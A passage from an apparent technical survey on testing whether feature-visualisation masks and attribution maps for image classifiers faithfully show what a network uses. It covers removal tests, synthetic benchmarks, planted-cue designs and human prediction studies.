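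One way to check a highlighted part is to repeat the synthesis with different reference images. If a mask for "hartebeest" marks grass when the references show grassland but not when they show bare ground, the grass came from the references. The layer-by-layer check would be less informative here, because VITAL optimises the same activations that the check compares.

Görgün and colleagues also compared how strongly 90 neurons in ResNet-50 responded to their own visualisations and to the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. Their score estimates the probability that a synthesised image activates the neuron more strongly than a photograph from this set does. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier recipe and 0.26 for MACO. This is surprising because the other two methods, unlike VITAL, maximise the response. Geirhos and colleagues, in contrast, found that visualisations usually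 produced much higher activations than photographs. The settings may explain the difference. For example, MACO optimises enlarged crops, so its patterns may be the wrong size when the network receives the whole picture. Before interpreting a mask, it is worth comparing the unit's response to the synthesised image with its response to photographs.

### Scores for the whole image

Fel and colleagues proposed three scores for comparing visualisation methods, all of them for class logits.

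The plausibility score is the distance between a visualisation and the nearest photograph of its class, measured in the activations of the network's intermediate layers. A lower score means the visualisation is more plausible.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a whole set of visualisations with a set of photographs. Another network, Inception v3, turns each image into a list of numbers, and the score compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

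FID = ‖μ_s − μ_n‖² + tr(Σ_s + Σ_n − 2(Σ_s Σ_n)^½)

where s stands for synthesised, n for natural, and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one number per image, this reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Averages of 5 and 2 with standard deviations of 1 and 3 would give 9 + 4 = 13. Lower is again better.

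The transferability score is the share of visualisations that other classifiers assign to the intended class. Fel and colleagues used six classifiers, including VGG16. The table shows results for 500 visualisations of FlexiViT's classes.

| Score | MACO | Fourier recipe | Optimising pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | 1,473 | 1,815 | 1,866 |
| FID (lower is better) | 231 | 250 | 247 |
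| Transferability to VGG16 (higher is better) | 64% | 30% | not reported |

Across three source networks and all six classifiers, transferability ranged from 48 to 97 per cent for MACO and from 20 to 64 per cent for the Fourier recipe. But such results depend heavily on the settings. When Görgün and colleagues made MACO images for ResNet-50, the network recognised only 29 per cent of them at 224 × 224 pixels and 2 per cent at 1,024 × 1,024.

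None of these scores measures whether a mask marks the right part, because an image's scores are the same whichever mask is drawn for it. Calculating the scores after applying each mask would favour masks that make the picture look more natural. If a unit responds to an odd patch of colour, a mask that hides the patch could improve the plausibility score by removing what the viewer needs to see. In the ablation on FlexiViT, applying MACO's mask improved plausibility from 618 to 572 and slightly worsened FID from 208 to 211.

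Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image does not necessarily explain a network. They add that an image may have to look less natural to show a misleading feature that the network relies on.

### Testing the highlighted part on photographs

A transfer test uses the highlighted part to make a prediction about photographs. Tagade and Rumbelow published a simple version. In ResNet-18, the prototype for "academic gown" showed a prominent face, while the prototype for "mortarboard", the flat academic cap, showed a much weaker one. So they predicted that the network would often mistake a mortarboard for a gown if a face was also present.

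They collected photographs of mortarboards with and without faces, all without gowns. The network correctly classified 92.3 per cent of the photographs without faces and 70.5 per cent of those with faces. The average probability it gave to "academic gown" was 0.05 without faces and 0.25 with them. This supports the prediction, but photographs of people wearing mortarboards differ from those of mortarboards alone in other ways, such as angle and background.

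The face in the gown prototype was also light-skinned, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns less often on people with darker skin. Its accuracy was 72.5 per cent for lighter-skinned people and 60 per cent for darker-skinned people. They collected 50 photographs per group, so the difference has a standard error of about 9 percentage points and could be due to chance.

Both predictions came from looking at whole prototypes. To test a mask, one also has to check the parts it faded out. The following procedure is a proposal:

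1. Write down what the marked part appears to show, in a form that could turn out to be wrong. For example, "this channel responds more strongly to a dog with floppy ears than to the same dog without them".
2. Write a similar prediction for an unmarked part of the same synthesised image, such as a collar.
3. Collect photographs that contain both parts, without using the unit's response to choose them.
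4. Make three edited copies of each photograph: one without the ears, one without the collar, and one with a change of similar size somewhere else.
5. Measure the unit's response to every version. For a channel, use the same summary throughout, such as the highest value in its activation map.
6. Add floppy ears to photographs of dogs without them and measure the response again.

The third copy in step 4 is a control because, as in any removal test, the edit itself can make a photograph unfamiliar to the network. Suppose the average response is 6.0 for the original photographs, 3.5 without the ears, 5.4 without the collar and 5.5 after the control edit. Removing the ears lowers the average response by 2.0 more than the control edit does, and removing the collar lowers it by only 0.1 more. The mask was therefore correct to highlight the ears over the collar. If removing the collar also lowered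 the response to 3.5, the ears would still matter, but the mask would have hidden an equally important part.

Each photograph serves as its own comparison, which makes the test more precise. If the extra fall from removing the ears has a standard deviation of 3 across 50 photographs, the standard error of its average is 3/√50, or about 0.42. An average extra fall of 2.0 would then be nearly five standard errors from zero.

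Unedited photographs are a useful supplement because they contain no editing artifacts. They should include ordinary pictures as well as those that activate the unit most. Otherwise, the researcher would miss cases where a floppy ear leaves the unit inactive. To test discrimination, the researcher again measures the margin between the target's logit and a rival's.

### What a failed transfer test can mean

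A failed test does not necessarily mean that the map is wrong. The person who looked at the highlighted part may have misnamed it. For example, the unit may respond to what looks like an ear only because it is a patch of brown fur, and a photograph still has fur after someone edits out the ears. Testing the fur and the outline separately would show which one the unit responds to.

If several descriptions fail, the next step is to go back to the synthesised image and remove the highlighted part. If this has no more effect than removing a random region, the map is probably wrong. If it has a large effect, the map may be right about the synthesised image, but the unit responds to something the photographs do not contain. The highlighted part is then a poor guide to how the network treats those photographs.

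Another possibility is that the unit responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Görgün and colleagues found examples among the channels of ResNet-50:

| Channel | Unrelated patterns that activate it |
|---|---|
| 485 | Burritos and dogs' bodies |
| 909 | Mattresses and racing cars |
| 1431 | Abacuses and bell peppers |
| 1524 | Submarines, lotion and bulbuls (a type of songbird) |

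MACO's visualisations of these channels mixed the patterns. To separate the patterns, Görgün and colleagues grouped similar patches of natural images and used VITAL to synthesise an image from each group.

Suppose a mask for channel 485 marks only a burrito, and of the 100 photographs that activate the channel most, 30 show burritos and 70 show dogs. Someone who counts how often the marked part appears might reject the mask because fewer than a third of the photographs contain it. But if removing the burritos sharply lowers the response in those 30 photographs, the mask does mark something that excites the channel. It would be misleading only if read as showing everything the channel responds to.

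The remedy is to group the strongly activating photographs before the test, then synthesise an image and compute its mask for each group. The transfer test can then use photographs of burritos for one mask and photographs of dogs for the other. Averaging the results over all the photographs would hide the difference between the groups, since removing burritos cannot change a picture that only shows a dog.

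## Can a map be checked against a known answer?

If a highlighted part turns out not to matter in photographs, the problem may be the map, the synthesised image or the person's description of the part. Knowing beforehand what the network relied on would make it easier to tell which. Outlines of objects drawn by people are the most convenient reference, but they record where an object is, not what the network uses. Several benchmarks therefore control what the network can use. Nearly all of them score maps on given images rather than synthesised ones.

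### Outlines drawn by people

Many photograph collections include a box or an outline around each object, and two common scores compare an importance map with it. Intersection over union (IoU), which *Network Dissection* used to match channels with concepts, compares the part of the map above a threshold, M, with the object's region, O:

IoU = area(M ∩ O) / area(M ∪ O)

If M and O each cover 20 per cent of the image and half of M lies inside O, they share 10 per cent and together cover 30 per cent, so the IoU is 0.33. The pointing game uses only the highest point of the map. An image counts as a hit if that point lies inside the object, and the score is the share of images that are hits.

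Both scores measure whether the map matches a person's judgement of where the object is, which is why Draelos and Carin rejected overlap as a test of explanations. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map has an IoU close to 0, while a program that outlines trains without using the network scores close to 1. A map can also do well on the pointing game by luck. If the object covers 40 per cent of a typical photograph, a random point scores 40 per cent, and the centre of the image usually does better.

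In *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) argue that such scores ignore the scene around the object. They looked for the channels that best predicted each class in a network trained to tell 13 kinds of cat apart. Some responded to fur patterns and others to background colours, so a faithful map would have to mark parts of the background too.

If people outlined what they recognise in a feature visualisation, the outlines would only show which parts they noticed. A class image may contain many scattered fragments of an object, and a viewer could miss some of them.

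### Fixing the answer in the data

To get a better reference, Oramas and colleagues built a dataset called an8Flower, in which they chose the difference between the classes. They rendered a 3D model of a plant from 40 viewpoints, then cropped and rotated the pictures to get 1,000 images per class. In the first version, six classes differ only in the colour of the flower. The second adds six classes in which the stem is coloured instead. The correct region is the coloured part, and the score is the area under the curve of IoU against threshold. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

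| Map | Six classes | Twelve classes |
|---|---|---|
| Selected channels, upsampled | 16.8 | 16.1 |
| Selected channels, guided backpropagation | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Selected channels, the researchers' own variant of guided backpropagation | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.5 | 14.8 |

The first three rows all use channels selected because they predict the class, so they mainly compare ways of tracing a channel back to pixels. Upsampling did worst of the three, which fits the misplacement found in prototype classifiers. However, guided backpropagation produces nearly the same maps when a network's weights are random, so part of its lead may come from sharply outlining plant parts.

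Oramas and colleagues do not report recolouring or removing the part to check that the network uses it. In the six-class version, a network must use the flower's colour to classify the pictures correctly, but it could get that colour from a single petal. If that petal makes up a quarter of the flower, a map that correctly highlights only the petal has an IoU of just 0.25. A third version has two classes, one with balls on the flower and one with thorns on the stem. A network could detect only thorns and assign every picture without them to the first class. A map that highlighted the balls would then be wrong, even though the researchers added them to define the class.

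Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, did check what their networks used. They wanted to know whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones, an assumption behind many attribution methods. They first tested it on ordinary datasets with DiffROAR, which builds on ROAR. It trains one network on images that keep only the top k per cent of the pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom k per cent:

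DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores 0 on average. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative when k was below 40 per cent, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to the new networks than those with the largest. Scores were positive for a simpler network trained on photographs of house numbers, and close to 0 for one trained on pictures of clothing. They were also positive for adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to mislead them.

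DiffROAR shares ROAR's weakness that a retrained network may use different pixels from the original. So Shah and colleagues also made BlockMNIST, a dataset with a known answer. Each image has a signal block and a null block, stacked in random order. The signal block shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block shows the same pattern of lines in every image.

The networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on new images, and blanking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged. This is good evidence that they relied on the digit. But the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

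#### Why gradients mark the empty place

Shah and colleagues call the problem feature leakage, meaning that the gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and all the others are 0. A network that adds up the first five numbers classifies every input correctly:

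f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

Its gradient is 1 at all five positions, regardless of which one contains the signal. Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width can likewise have equally large gradients wherever the signal might occur and zero gradients elsewhere. They also made a version of BlockMNIST in which the digit is always on top. On this version, the gradients of ordinary networks marked the digit and not the null block.

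The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, because a digit in the other block would change the output, and is misleading only as a guide to what determined the output for this image. This matters for masks such as MACO's, which add up gradients. An area of a synthesised image could look important because the optimiser could have placed the pattern there, even if it never did. The BlockMNIST experiments used existing images, so they don't show how often this happens during synthesis.

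### Making the rest of the image irrelevant

Another way to know the answer is to combine several photographs and ask for a map of one photograph's class. In the Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), the photographs form a grid, and the score is the share of the positive importance A⁺ that falls in the right cell:

L = Σ_(p in cell) A⁺(p) / Σ_(all p) A⁺(p)

A perfect map scores 1. In a 2 × 2 grid, a uniform map scores 0.25.

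*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) points out a flaw in the game. The game uses photographs that the network classifies confidently, on the assumption that each contains little evidence for the other classes. But in a grid with two breeds of dog, the features of one dog affected the logit for the other breed, so a map that highlighted both dogs could score lower even if it was faithful.

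Their own test, DiFull, rules this out by changing the network. It passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own final classification step. Pixels in one cell then cannot affect the logits for another, so any importance assigned to the wrong cell is certainly an error. A milder version, DiPart, separates only the final step, so receptive fields can still reach into neighbouring cells. The two versions gave very similar results.

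Rao and colleagues tested VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on 2 × 2 grids of ImageNet photographs and computed 2,000 maps per method in each test. In DiFull and DiPart, they put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. Grad-CAM marked both, although only one could affect the logit being explained. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, so it gives a channel the same weight at every position, and its score cannot exceed 0.5 if the two photographs activate the channels equally. Layer-CAM does not average the gradients and avoided the error.

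Gradient methods scored nearly perfectly on DiFull, but this was almost inevitable because the gradient of a disconnected pixel is zero. On GridPG, the same methods did poorly when computed at the input pixels, placing almost as much positive importance outside the right cell as inside it. When Rao and colleagues computed the maps at the last convolutional layer instead, integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from explaining only the end of the network.

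Smoothing had a similar effect. On VGG-11, integrated gradients computed for the pixels did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer after a wide blur. Blurring also helped another method, which multiplies each gradient by its pixel value, on VGG-11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues traced this difference to batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations inside the network. A method's score on one network may therefore be a poor predictor of its score on another.

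*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), a longer version of the work, keeps the same three tests. They can show that a map highlights the wrong photograph, but not whether it highlights the right part of the correct photograph. For example, a map that highlights the sky above a dog scores as well as one that highlights the dog's muzzle.

### Measuring the answer by removing parts

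*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests maps at the level of parts and measures which parts the network uses. Its dataset contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. There are 4 designs for the beak, 3 for the eyes, 6 for the wings, 4 for the feet and 9 for the tail, which allows 2,592 combinations.

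A few parts are often enough to identify a species, so a network could ignore the beak. Knowing how the images were made therefore doesn't tell us which parts the network uses. Hesse and colleagues render each test image again with one part missing and record how far the logit falls. This resembles an ordinary removal test, but the bird looks natural without the part, with no grey patch over the gap. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the network has already been trained on such images before the test. If several species fit the parts that remain, the training label gives them equal probability.

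The correctness score compares the map's ranking of the parts with the ranking by actual effect, using Spearman's rank correlation ρ:

score = (1 + ρ) / 2

Suppose removing the wings lowers the logit by 6, the beak by 4, the tail by 2, the eyes by 1 and the feet by 0. If the map ranks the beak first, the wings second and the rest correctly, ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

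Another score comes close to testing discrimination. It uses two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. The map for each species should give more importance to the parts that species shares with the bird. Hesse and colleagues use only images where removing parts confirms that the network makes the same distinction.

They tested 24 combinations of network and method. BagNet scored best overall. It classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, so its maps closely match how it works. Every method was weak on correctness. The maps often marked the right parts but did not reliably show which mattered more. Grad-CAM tended to miss parts, perhaps because its grid is coarse and the parts are small. The ranking of the methods also differed between networks.

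ProtoPNet, the prototype classifier that upsamples its similarity maps, did badly here too. Of 1,000 patches it highlighted in test images, 26.3 per cent overlapped none of the parts that define the bird's species, and 18.5 per cent contained four or five such parts.

The measured answer can itself be wrong, because removing one part at a time misses parts that can replace one another. The benchmark also counts a part or background object as unimportant if removing it lowers the logit by less than 5 per cent, but logits have no natural zero, so 5 per cent has no fixed meaning. Measuring how far the logit's margin over a rival class falls would avoid this second problem.

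### Synthesised patches with a known role

*Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest published test to one on feature visualisations. They argue that planting a cue in a dataset does not guarantee that the network learns to use it. So they used a network already trained on ImageNet to synthesise the cue, by optimising small patches on a background of noise. The test images were therefore synthesised, but they were not ordinary feature visualisations.

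In the main experiment, one patch raises the output for class A. A second patch raises the output for class B but should have no effect on class A. If A(·) is the output for class A with the listed patches present, the optimiser penalises any effect of the second patch:

(A(both) − A(first))² + (A(second) − A(neither))²

A map for class A should therefore ignore the second patch. Khakzar and colleagues generated 1,000 such images and compared the importance given to this patch with the total.

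In a second experiment, the image contains only one patch, which affects one class and not another. The score is the correlation, across images, between how strongly the patch stands out in the first class's map and in the second's. In a third experiment, either of two patches alone produces the full output, and the score is the correlation between the importance the map gives each patch. Lower scores are better in the first two experiments, and higher scores are better in the third.

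| Method | Irrelevant patch | One patch, two classes | Two interchangeable patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| Fixed-area masks | 0.047 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| Plain gradients | 0.835 | 0.684 | 0.310 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.979 | 0.703 |

The fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues were best at avoiding the irrelevant patch. But when the image contained only one patch, they tended to mark it even for the class that the patch did not affect. With two interchangeable patches, they usually marked only one, as with the synthesised dog with two eyes. Guided backpropagation scored best in the third experiment, but it also marked the irrelevant patch, so it probably marks whatever is in the image.

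The penalty only pushes the second patch's effect on class A towards zero, although Khakzar and colleagues say the patch is guaranteed to have no effect. They acknowledge that balancing the terms of the optimisation was difficult. A stricter version would measure the remaining effect in each image and discard images where it is too large. The experiments did not test transparency masks from MACO or an alpha channel.

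The benchmarks differ most in how they establish that the network uses the intended part:

| Benchmark | Intended part | How the researchers know the network uses it |
|---|---|---|
| an8Flower | The coloured part of a plant | No check reported |
| GridPG | One photograph in a grid | They assume it, because the network classifies each photograph confidently |
| DiFull | One photograph in a grid | They disconnect the other photographs |
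| BlockMNIST | The block with the digit | Accuracy is nearly perfect, and blanking the other block changes almost nothing |
| FunnyBirds | Parts of a bird | They remove each part and measure the logit |
| Khakzar and colleagues | A synthesised patch | They optimise the patch to have the desired effect |

### A known cue in a synthesised class image

One could test masks on feature visualisations directly by planting a cue in the training data, synthesising the class image and checking whether the mask marks the cue. No published study appears to have done all of this, but Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) came close in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained an ImageNet classifier to mislabel images that contained certain triggers, for example to label any image with a smiley-face patch as a bullfrog. The four patch triggers worked in 92 to 98 per cent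 of test images, so the network did use them.

Researchers first gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a patch trigger. Most methods struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector. The researchers then used nine methods to synthesise images for the wrong class, and asked 100 people per method to pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. No method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and class images made with the Fourier recipe were among the least successful.

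A wrong choice could mean that the trigger was missing from the synthesised image or that people failed to recognise it. Casper and colleagues did not score masks on these images. They caution that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so finding them may be easier than finding ordinary features. A mask that misses a planted trigger is therefore unlikely to find weaker features, but a mask that finds the trigger may still miss them.

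The following design would add the missing steps:

1. Give each of ten classes its own small symbol, and paste it at random places into photographs that have nothing to do with the class. Paste in a decoy symbol too, equally often in every class.
2. Leave the class symbol out of some training images, and label these as equally likely to belong to any class.
3. Train the network and test it on new images. Swapping in another class's symbol should change the prediction to that class, and removing the decoy should change nothing.
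4. Write down a rule for finding the symbol before synthesising any images.
5. Synthesise 100 images for one class logit from different random starts, with a decoy fixed in one corner throughout. Apply the rule to each image.
6. Compute the masks and score them only on images in which the rule found the symbol.

Every class has a symbol, so the network cannot recognise a class by the absence of one, as it could with the thorns in an8Flower. Optimisation does not reward drawing a decoy, so the test includes a fixed one, vivid enough that the mask might mark it by mistake.

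The rule must not use the network under test, or it would favour whatever excites that network. One option is to slide a picture T of the symbol across the image and compute its correlation with each patch P of the same size:

c = Σᵢ (Tᵢ − T̄)(Pᵢ − P̄) / √(Σᵢ (Tᵢ − T̄)² · Σᵢ (Pᵢ − P̄)²)

where T̄ and P̄ are averages. This measure ignores overall brightness and contrast, which are often unusual in synthesised images. The researcher repeats the search for several sizes and rotations of the symbol. The threshold for c can come from ordinary test images, set so that the rule finds the symbol in no more than 1 per cent of the images that lack it.

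If C is the area in which the rule found the symbol, the mask's score is

E = (share of the mask's total value inside C) / (share of the image inside C)

A uniform mask has an E of 1. If the symbols cover 8 per cent of the image and contain 48 per cent of the mask's total value, E is 48 / 8 = 6. Copies of the mask shifted by random distances show what E to expect by chance, and an edge detector provides a second comparison. If copies of the symbol fill most of the image, E cannot rise much above 1, so the image is unsuitable for this test.

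#### Two ways to fail

A poor result can mean either that the symbol never appeared in the synthesised image or that the mask missed it. Counting both as failures of the mask could rank the methods incorrectly, as these invented results show.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Images synthesised | 100 | 100 |
| Images in which the rule found the symbol | 60 | 90 |
| Of these, images in which the mask marked it | 48 | 54 |
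| Success of the synthesis | 60% | 90% |
| Success of the mask | 80% | 60% |

Method B marks the symbol in more images overall (54 against 48), but method A has the better mask. Where possible, a test should apply both methods to the same images, since the symbol may be easier to mark in some than in others. This is impossible for an alpha channel, because the optimiser produces the image and the mask together.

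If the symbol never appears, the researcher can paste the real one into the finished image. A large rise in the logit means the optimiser missed something the network uses, perhaps because the regulariser suppressed it. If the logit hardly changes, the image may already contain a pattern that has the same effect on the network but does not match the rule. With a learned prior, the symbol may also be missing because the prior cannot produce something that was absent from its training data.

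If the planted symbol appears in the visualisation but the mask marks something else, a removal test with matched random regions can show whether the mask is wrong. If removing the marked region has a much larger effect than removing the random ones, the optimiser has found another pattern, besides the symbol, that activates the network.

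## Do highlighted regions help people predict what a network does?

Removal tests and planted cues compare an importance map with the network. A map can do well on these tests and still be useless to the viewer, for example because it marks a part everyone would have noticed anyway. To find out whether a visualisation teaches people anything, researchers ask them to make predictions about a network and count how many are right.

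The usual design is a forced choice. A participant sees several reference images, which strongly excite a unit, and then picks which of two new images, called queries, excites it more. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. The network's activations determine the correct answer, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds convincing.

### Synthesised images against photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used 45 channels of Inception-V1 to test ten people familiar with convolutional networks. The two queries were a photograph that activated the channel strongly and one that activated it very little. The references were nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, either synthesised with Olah and colleagues' method or taken from ImageNet. In a third condition,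 participants saw no references.

Participants chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with synthesised references and in 92 per cent with photographs. Without references, they were close to chance. A second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, varied the number of references. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 64 per cent for synthesised images and 73 per cent for photographs. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy was 72 per cent for synthesised images and 91 per cent for photographs. Experts did not do significantly better than laypeople.

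Using photographs as queries might give photographs an unfair advantage as references, but Borowski and colleagues argue that the task should use natural images because people mainly want to know how a network treats them.

The design is also limited as a test of importance maps because the two queries are unrelated pictures from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. A participant can match their overall colour or texture to the references without knowing which part of the image drives the response.

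### Which patch matters?

A follow-up by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, closed this loophole. Both queries were copies of the same photograph, each with a square patch covering a different 16 per cent of it. One patch was placed where it reduced the channel's activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. To choose correctly, a participant had to know which part of the photograph had more effect on the channel's activation, which is what a good importance map should show.

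The researchers tested 18 channels from nine layers of Inception-V1. They assigned 50 people from the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to each of five groups, which saw different references:

- nine synthesised images
- nine photographs
- four synthesised images and five photographs
- nine photographs, blurred except for one patch
- no references

People without references were right 60 per cent of the time, and people with synthesised images 67 per cent. The other three groups scored between 66 and 67 per cent. Only the group without references differed significantly from the rest. The two lead researchers also took the test and were just 1 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the crowdworkers.

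Even the small advantage over no references looks less impressive beside simple rules that use no visualisation. Always choosing the copy in which the patch hides less of the main object is right 63 per cent of the time, and so is always choosing the copy in which it hides the area with less contrast. Accuracy also varied greatly between channels and tended to be higher when the two patches had very different effects on the activation.

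The blurred photographs are the closest of these conditions to a masked feature visualisation. The sharp patch was the one that kept the channel's activation highest when everything else was blurred, so the highlighting was correct by direct measurement. People who saw these photographs did no better than people who saw the ordinary ones, so correct highlighting does not necessarily improve predictions. However, this result comes from natural images, and the square patch had a fixed size that may have cut off part of the relevant pattern.

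### MACO with and without its mask

Fel and colleagues used the same task to test MACO. The most relevant comparison here is between a group that saw MACO's synthesised images with the transparency mask and a group that saw them without it. The mask is made by adding up gradients from the synthesis. A third group saw images made with Olah and colleagues' method, and a control group saw no visualisations.

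They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, which left 174, or about 43 per group. Each participant answered 57 questions, covering 19 ImageNet classes in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. All the units were class outputs, such as "broccoli", "obelisk" and "Nile crocodile". For each question, participants in the three visualisation groups saw four synthesised images beside two copies of a photograph, each with different parts covered.

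The researchers changed how they placed the patches after a pilot with 42 people. Under the original procedure, the less harmful patch often landed on the background, and even people who saw no visualisations were right 83 per cent of the time. In the main study, they put this patch on an object of another class or on a different part of the same object.

They report the results as differences in log odds. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the log odds are

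ln(p / (1 − p))

An accuracy of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1 and log odds of 1.10. Adding 0.69 to the log odds doubles the odds. All four differences in the table are significant, and each has a standard error of 0.13.

| Comparison | Difference in log odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with mask, against no visualisation | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| MACO without mask, against no visualisation | 0.92 | 2.5 |
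| MACO with mask, against the older method | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| MACO without mask, against the older method | 0.66 | 1.9 |

MACO's images helped people predict the networks' responses to photographs, with or without the mask. Fel and colleagues found no significant difference between these two conditions, or between showing people the older method's images and showing them no visualisation. Predictions were least accurate for the vision transformer.

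#### How large an effect could the study have detected?

Subtracting the first two rows gives a difference of 0.69 − 0.92 = −0.23 between the MACO groups, so people who saw the mask did slightly worse. If this difference also has a standard error of about 0.13, we can estimate how large an effect the study could have missed.

The researchers used Tukey's method to correct for the six pairwise comparisons among the four groups. With this correction, a difference must exceed about 2.57 standard errors, or 0.33, to count as significant. The corresponding range for the effect of the mask is −0.23 ± 0.33, or −0.56 to 0.10. If people are right 75 per cent of the time without the mask, the results are compatible with an accuracy anywhere between 63 and 77 per cent with it.

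A true difference of about 0.44, equivalent to a rise from 75 to 82 per cent, would have an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance. A rise from 75 to 79 per cent would have only about a 20 per cent chance. The study therefore gives some evidence against a large benefit from the mask, but it could easily have missed a small one, and it does not establish that the mask does harm.

The result for the older method shows how easily people can misread a non-significant difference as no difference. The method's advantage over no visualisation was 0.69 − 0.43 = 0.26. In the experiment of Zimmermann and colleagues, the rise from 60 to 67 per cent corresponds to about 0.30. The benefit was almost the same in both studies but significant in only one. Fel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the older method does not help people understand deeper networks.

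#### Why the mask could be right and still not help

Even a much larger study with no difference between the MACO groups would not show that the mask is unfaithful. Once people recognise broccoli in a synthesised image, they can guess that covering the broccoli in a photograph will lower the response, so a mask that marks the broccoli gives them no new information. The mask would be more informative for units inside the network, whose role has no obvious name.

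The mask can also be correct for the synthesised image but unhelpful for the photographs in the questions, for example if it marks an exaggerated texture that real objects lack. Fading out the surroundings can remove context that people need to recognise the marked part, which would cancel some of the benefit of highlighting.

A mask could also improve predictions without being faithful. A program that outlines recognisable objects without using the network might help people guess the class and then cover the right object. Accuracy in this task measures what people learn from a picture, so it cannot replace the removal and randomisation tests.

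### VITAL's studies

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 volunteers to evaluate synthesised images in three ways. In the first part, participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each image reflected it. In the second, they rated how well images for neurons inside the network matched natural patches that excite those neurons. In the third, they described an image in their own words without having seen its class name, and the researchers used a language model to measure how close each description was to that name.

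VITAL did best in all three parts. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of MACO or DeepInversion, an older method that combines the class logit with statistics of the network's activations. This is good evidence that people recognise what VITAL's images depict. But the ratings do not test whether people can predict what the network does, and the second part favours VITAL because its optimiser already matches the activations of natural patches.

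In a smaller study that came closer to testing prediction, Görgün and colleagues asked 42 people forced-choice questions about four class outputs and nine inner neurons of ResNet50, following the procedure of the earlier studies. The table also gives the share of each method's class images that CLIP classified correctly.

| Method | People, class outputs | People, inner neurons | CLIP, class images |
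|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not tested | 29.9% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% | 12.9% |
| Fourier recipe | 90.5% | 87.3% | 6.7% |

The percentages for people are less decisive than they look. For class outputs, they are consistent with 42 answers per method, so MACO's 92.9 per cent would be 39 correct answers, three fewer than VITAL's. For inner neurons, they are consistent with 126 answers per method, 120 of them correct with VITAL and 112 with MACO. Even if all the answers were independent, that second gap would be just under two standard errors.

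The researchers do not report testing a group without visualisations. In MACO's pilot, a group without them scored 83 per cent, so many of the correct answers here may be due to easy questions. The researchers also compare images with and without VITAL's transparency mask only in example pictures, so neither study shows whether the mask helped anyone.

### Can a program stand in for the participants?

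Studies with people are slow and expensive, which makes automated evaluation attractive. Görgün and colleagues used CLIP for this. They put each class name into 80 phrases such as "a photo of a {label}" and averaged CLIP's numerical representations of these phrases. They then checked which class's average was closest to CLIP's representation of a synthesised image.

CLIP ranked the four methods in the same order as the participants did, apart from the tie at 100 per cent, but the gaps between its scores bore little relation to the gaps between theirs. CLIP put VITAL 54 percentage points ahead of MACO, while participants' results for the two methods differed by about three answers on questions about class outputs. For one vision transformer, CLIP recognised 68.2 per cent of VITAL's images but only 64.8 per cent of real photographs that the transformer had classified correctly. This suggests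 that the CLIP score probably rewards typical-looking images, which do not necessarily show what a network uses.

There is also evidence from attribution methods that automated scores can mislead. Borowski and colleagues cite a study by Biessmann and Refiano in which automated measures of explanation quality did not match people's rankings.

For masks, a more suitable automated judge would be a program that takes the forced-choice test itself. The program could pass the marked region of the synthesised image and the two parts of the photograph that the test covers through a second network, then compare the resulting lists of numbers. It would predict that covering the part more similar to the marked region lowers the response more. It could answer thousands of questions for every mask, but its scores could substitute for human accuracy only if they rose and fell with people's accuracy on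 a sample of the same questions.

### Pictures tuned to look intelligible

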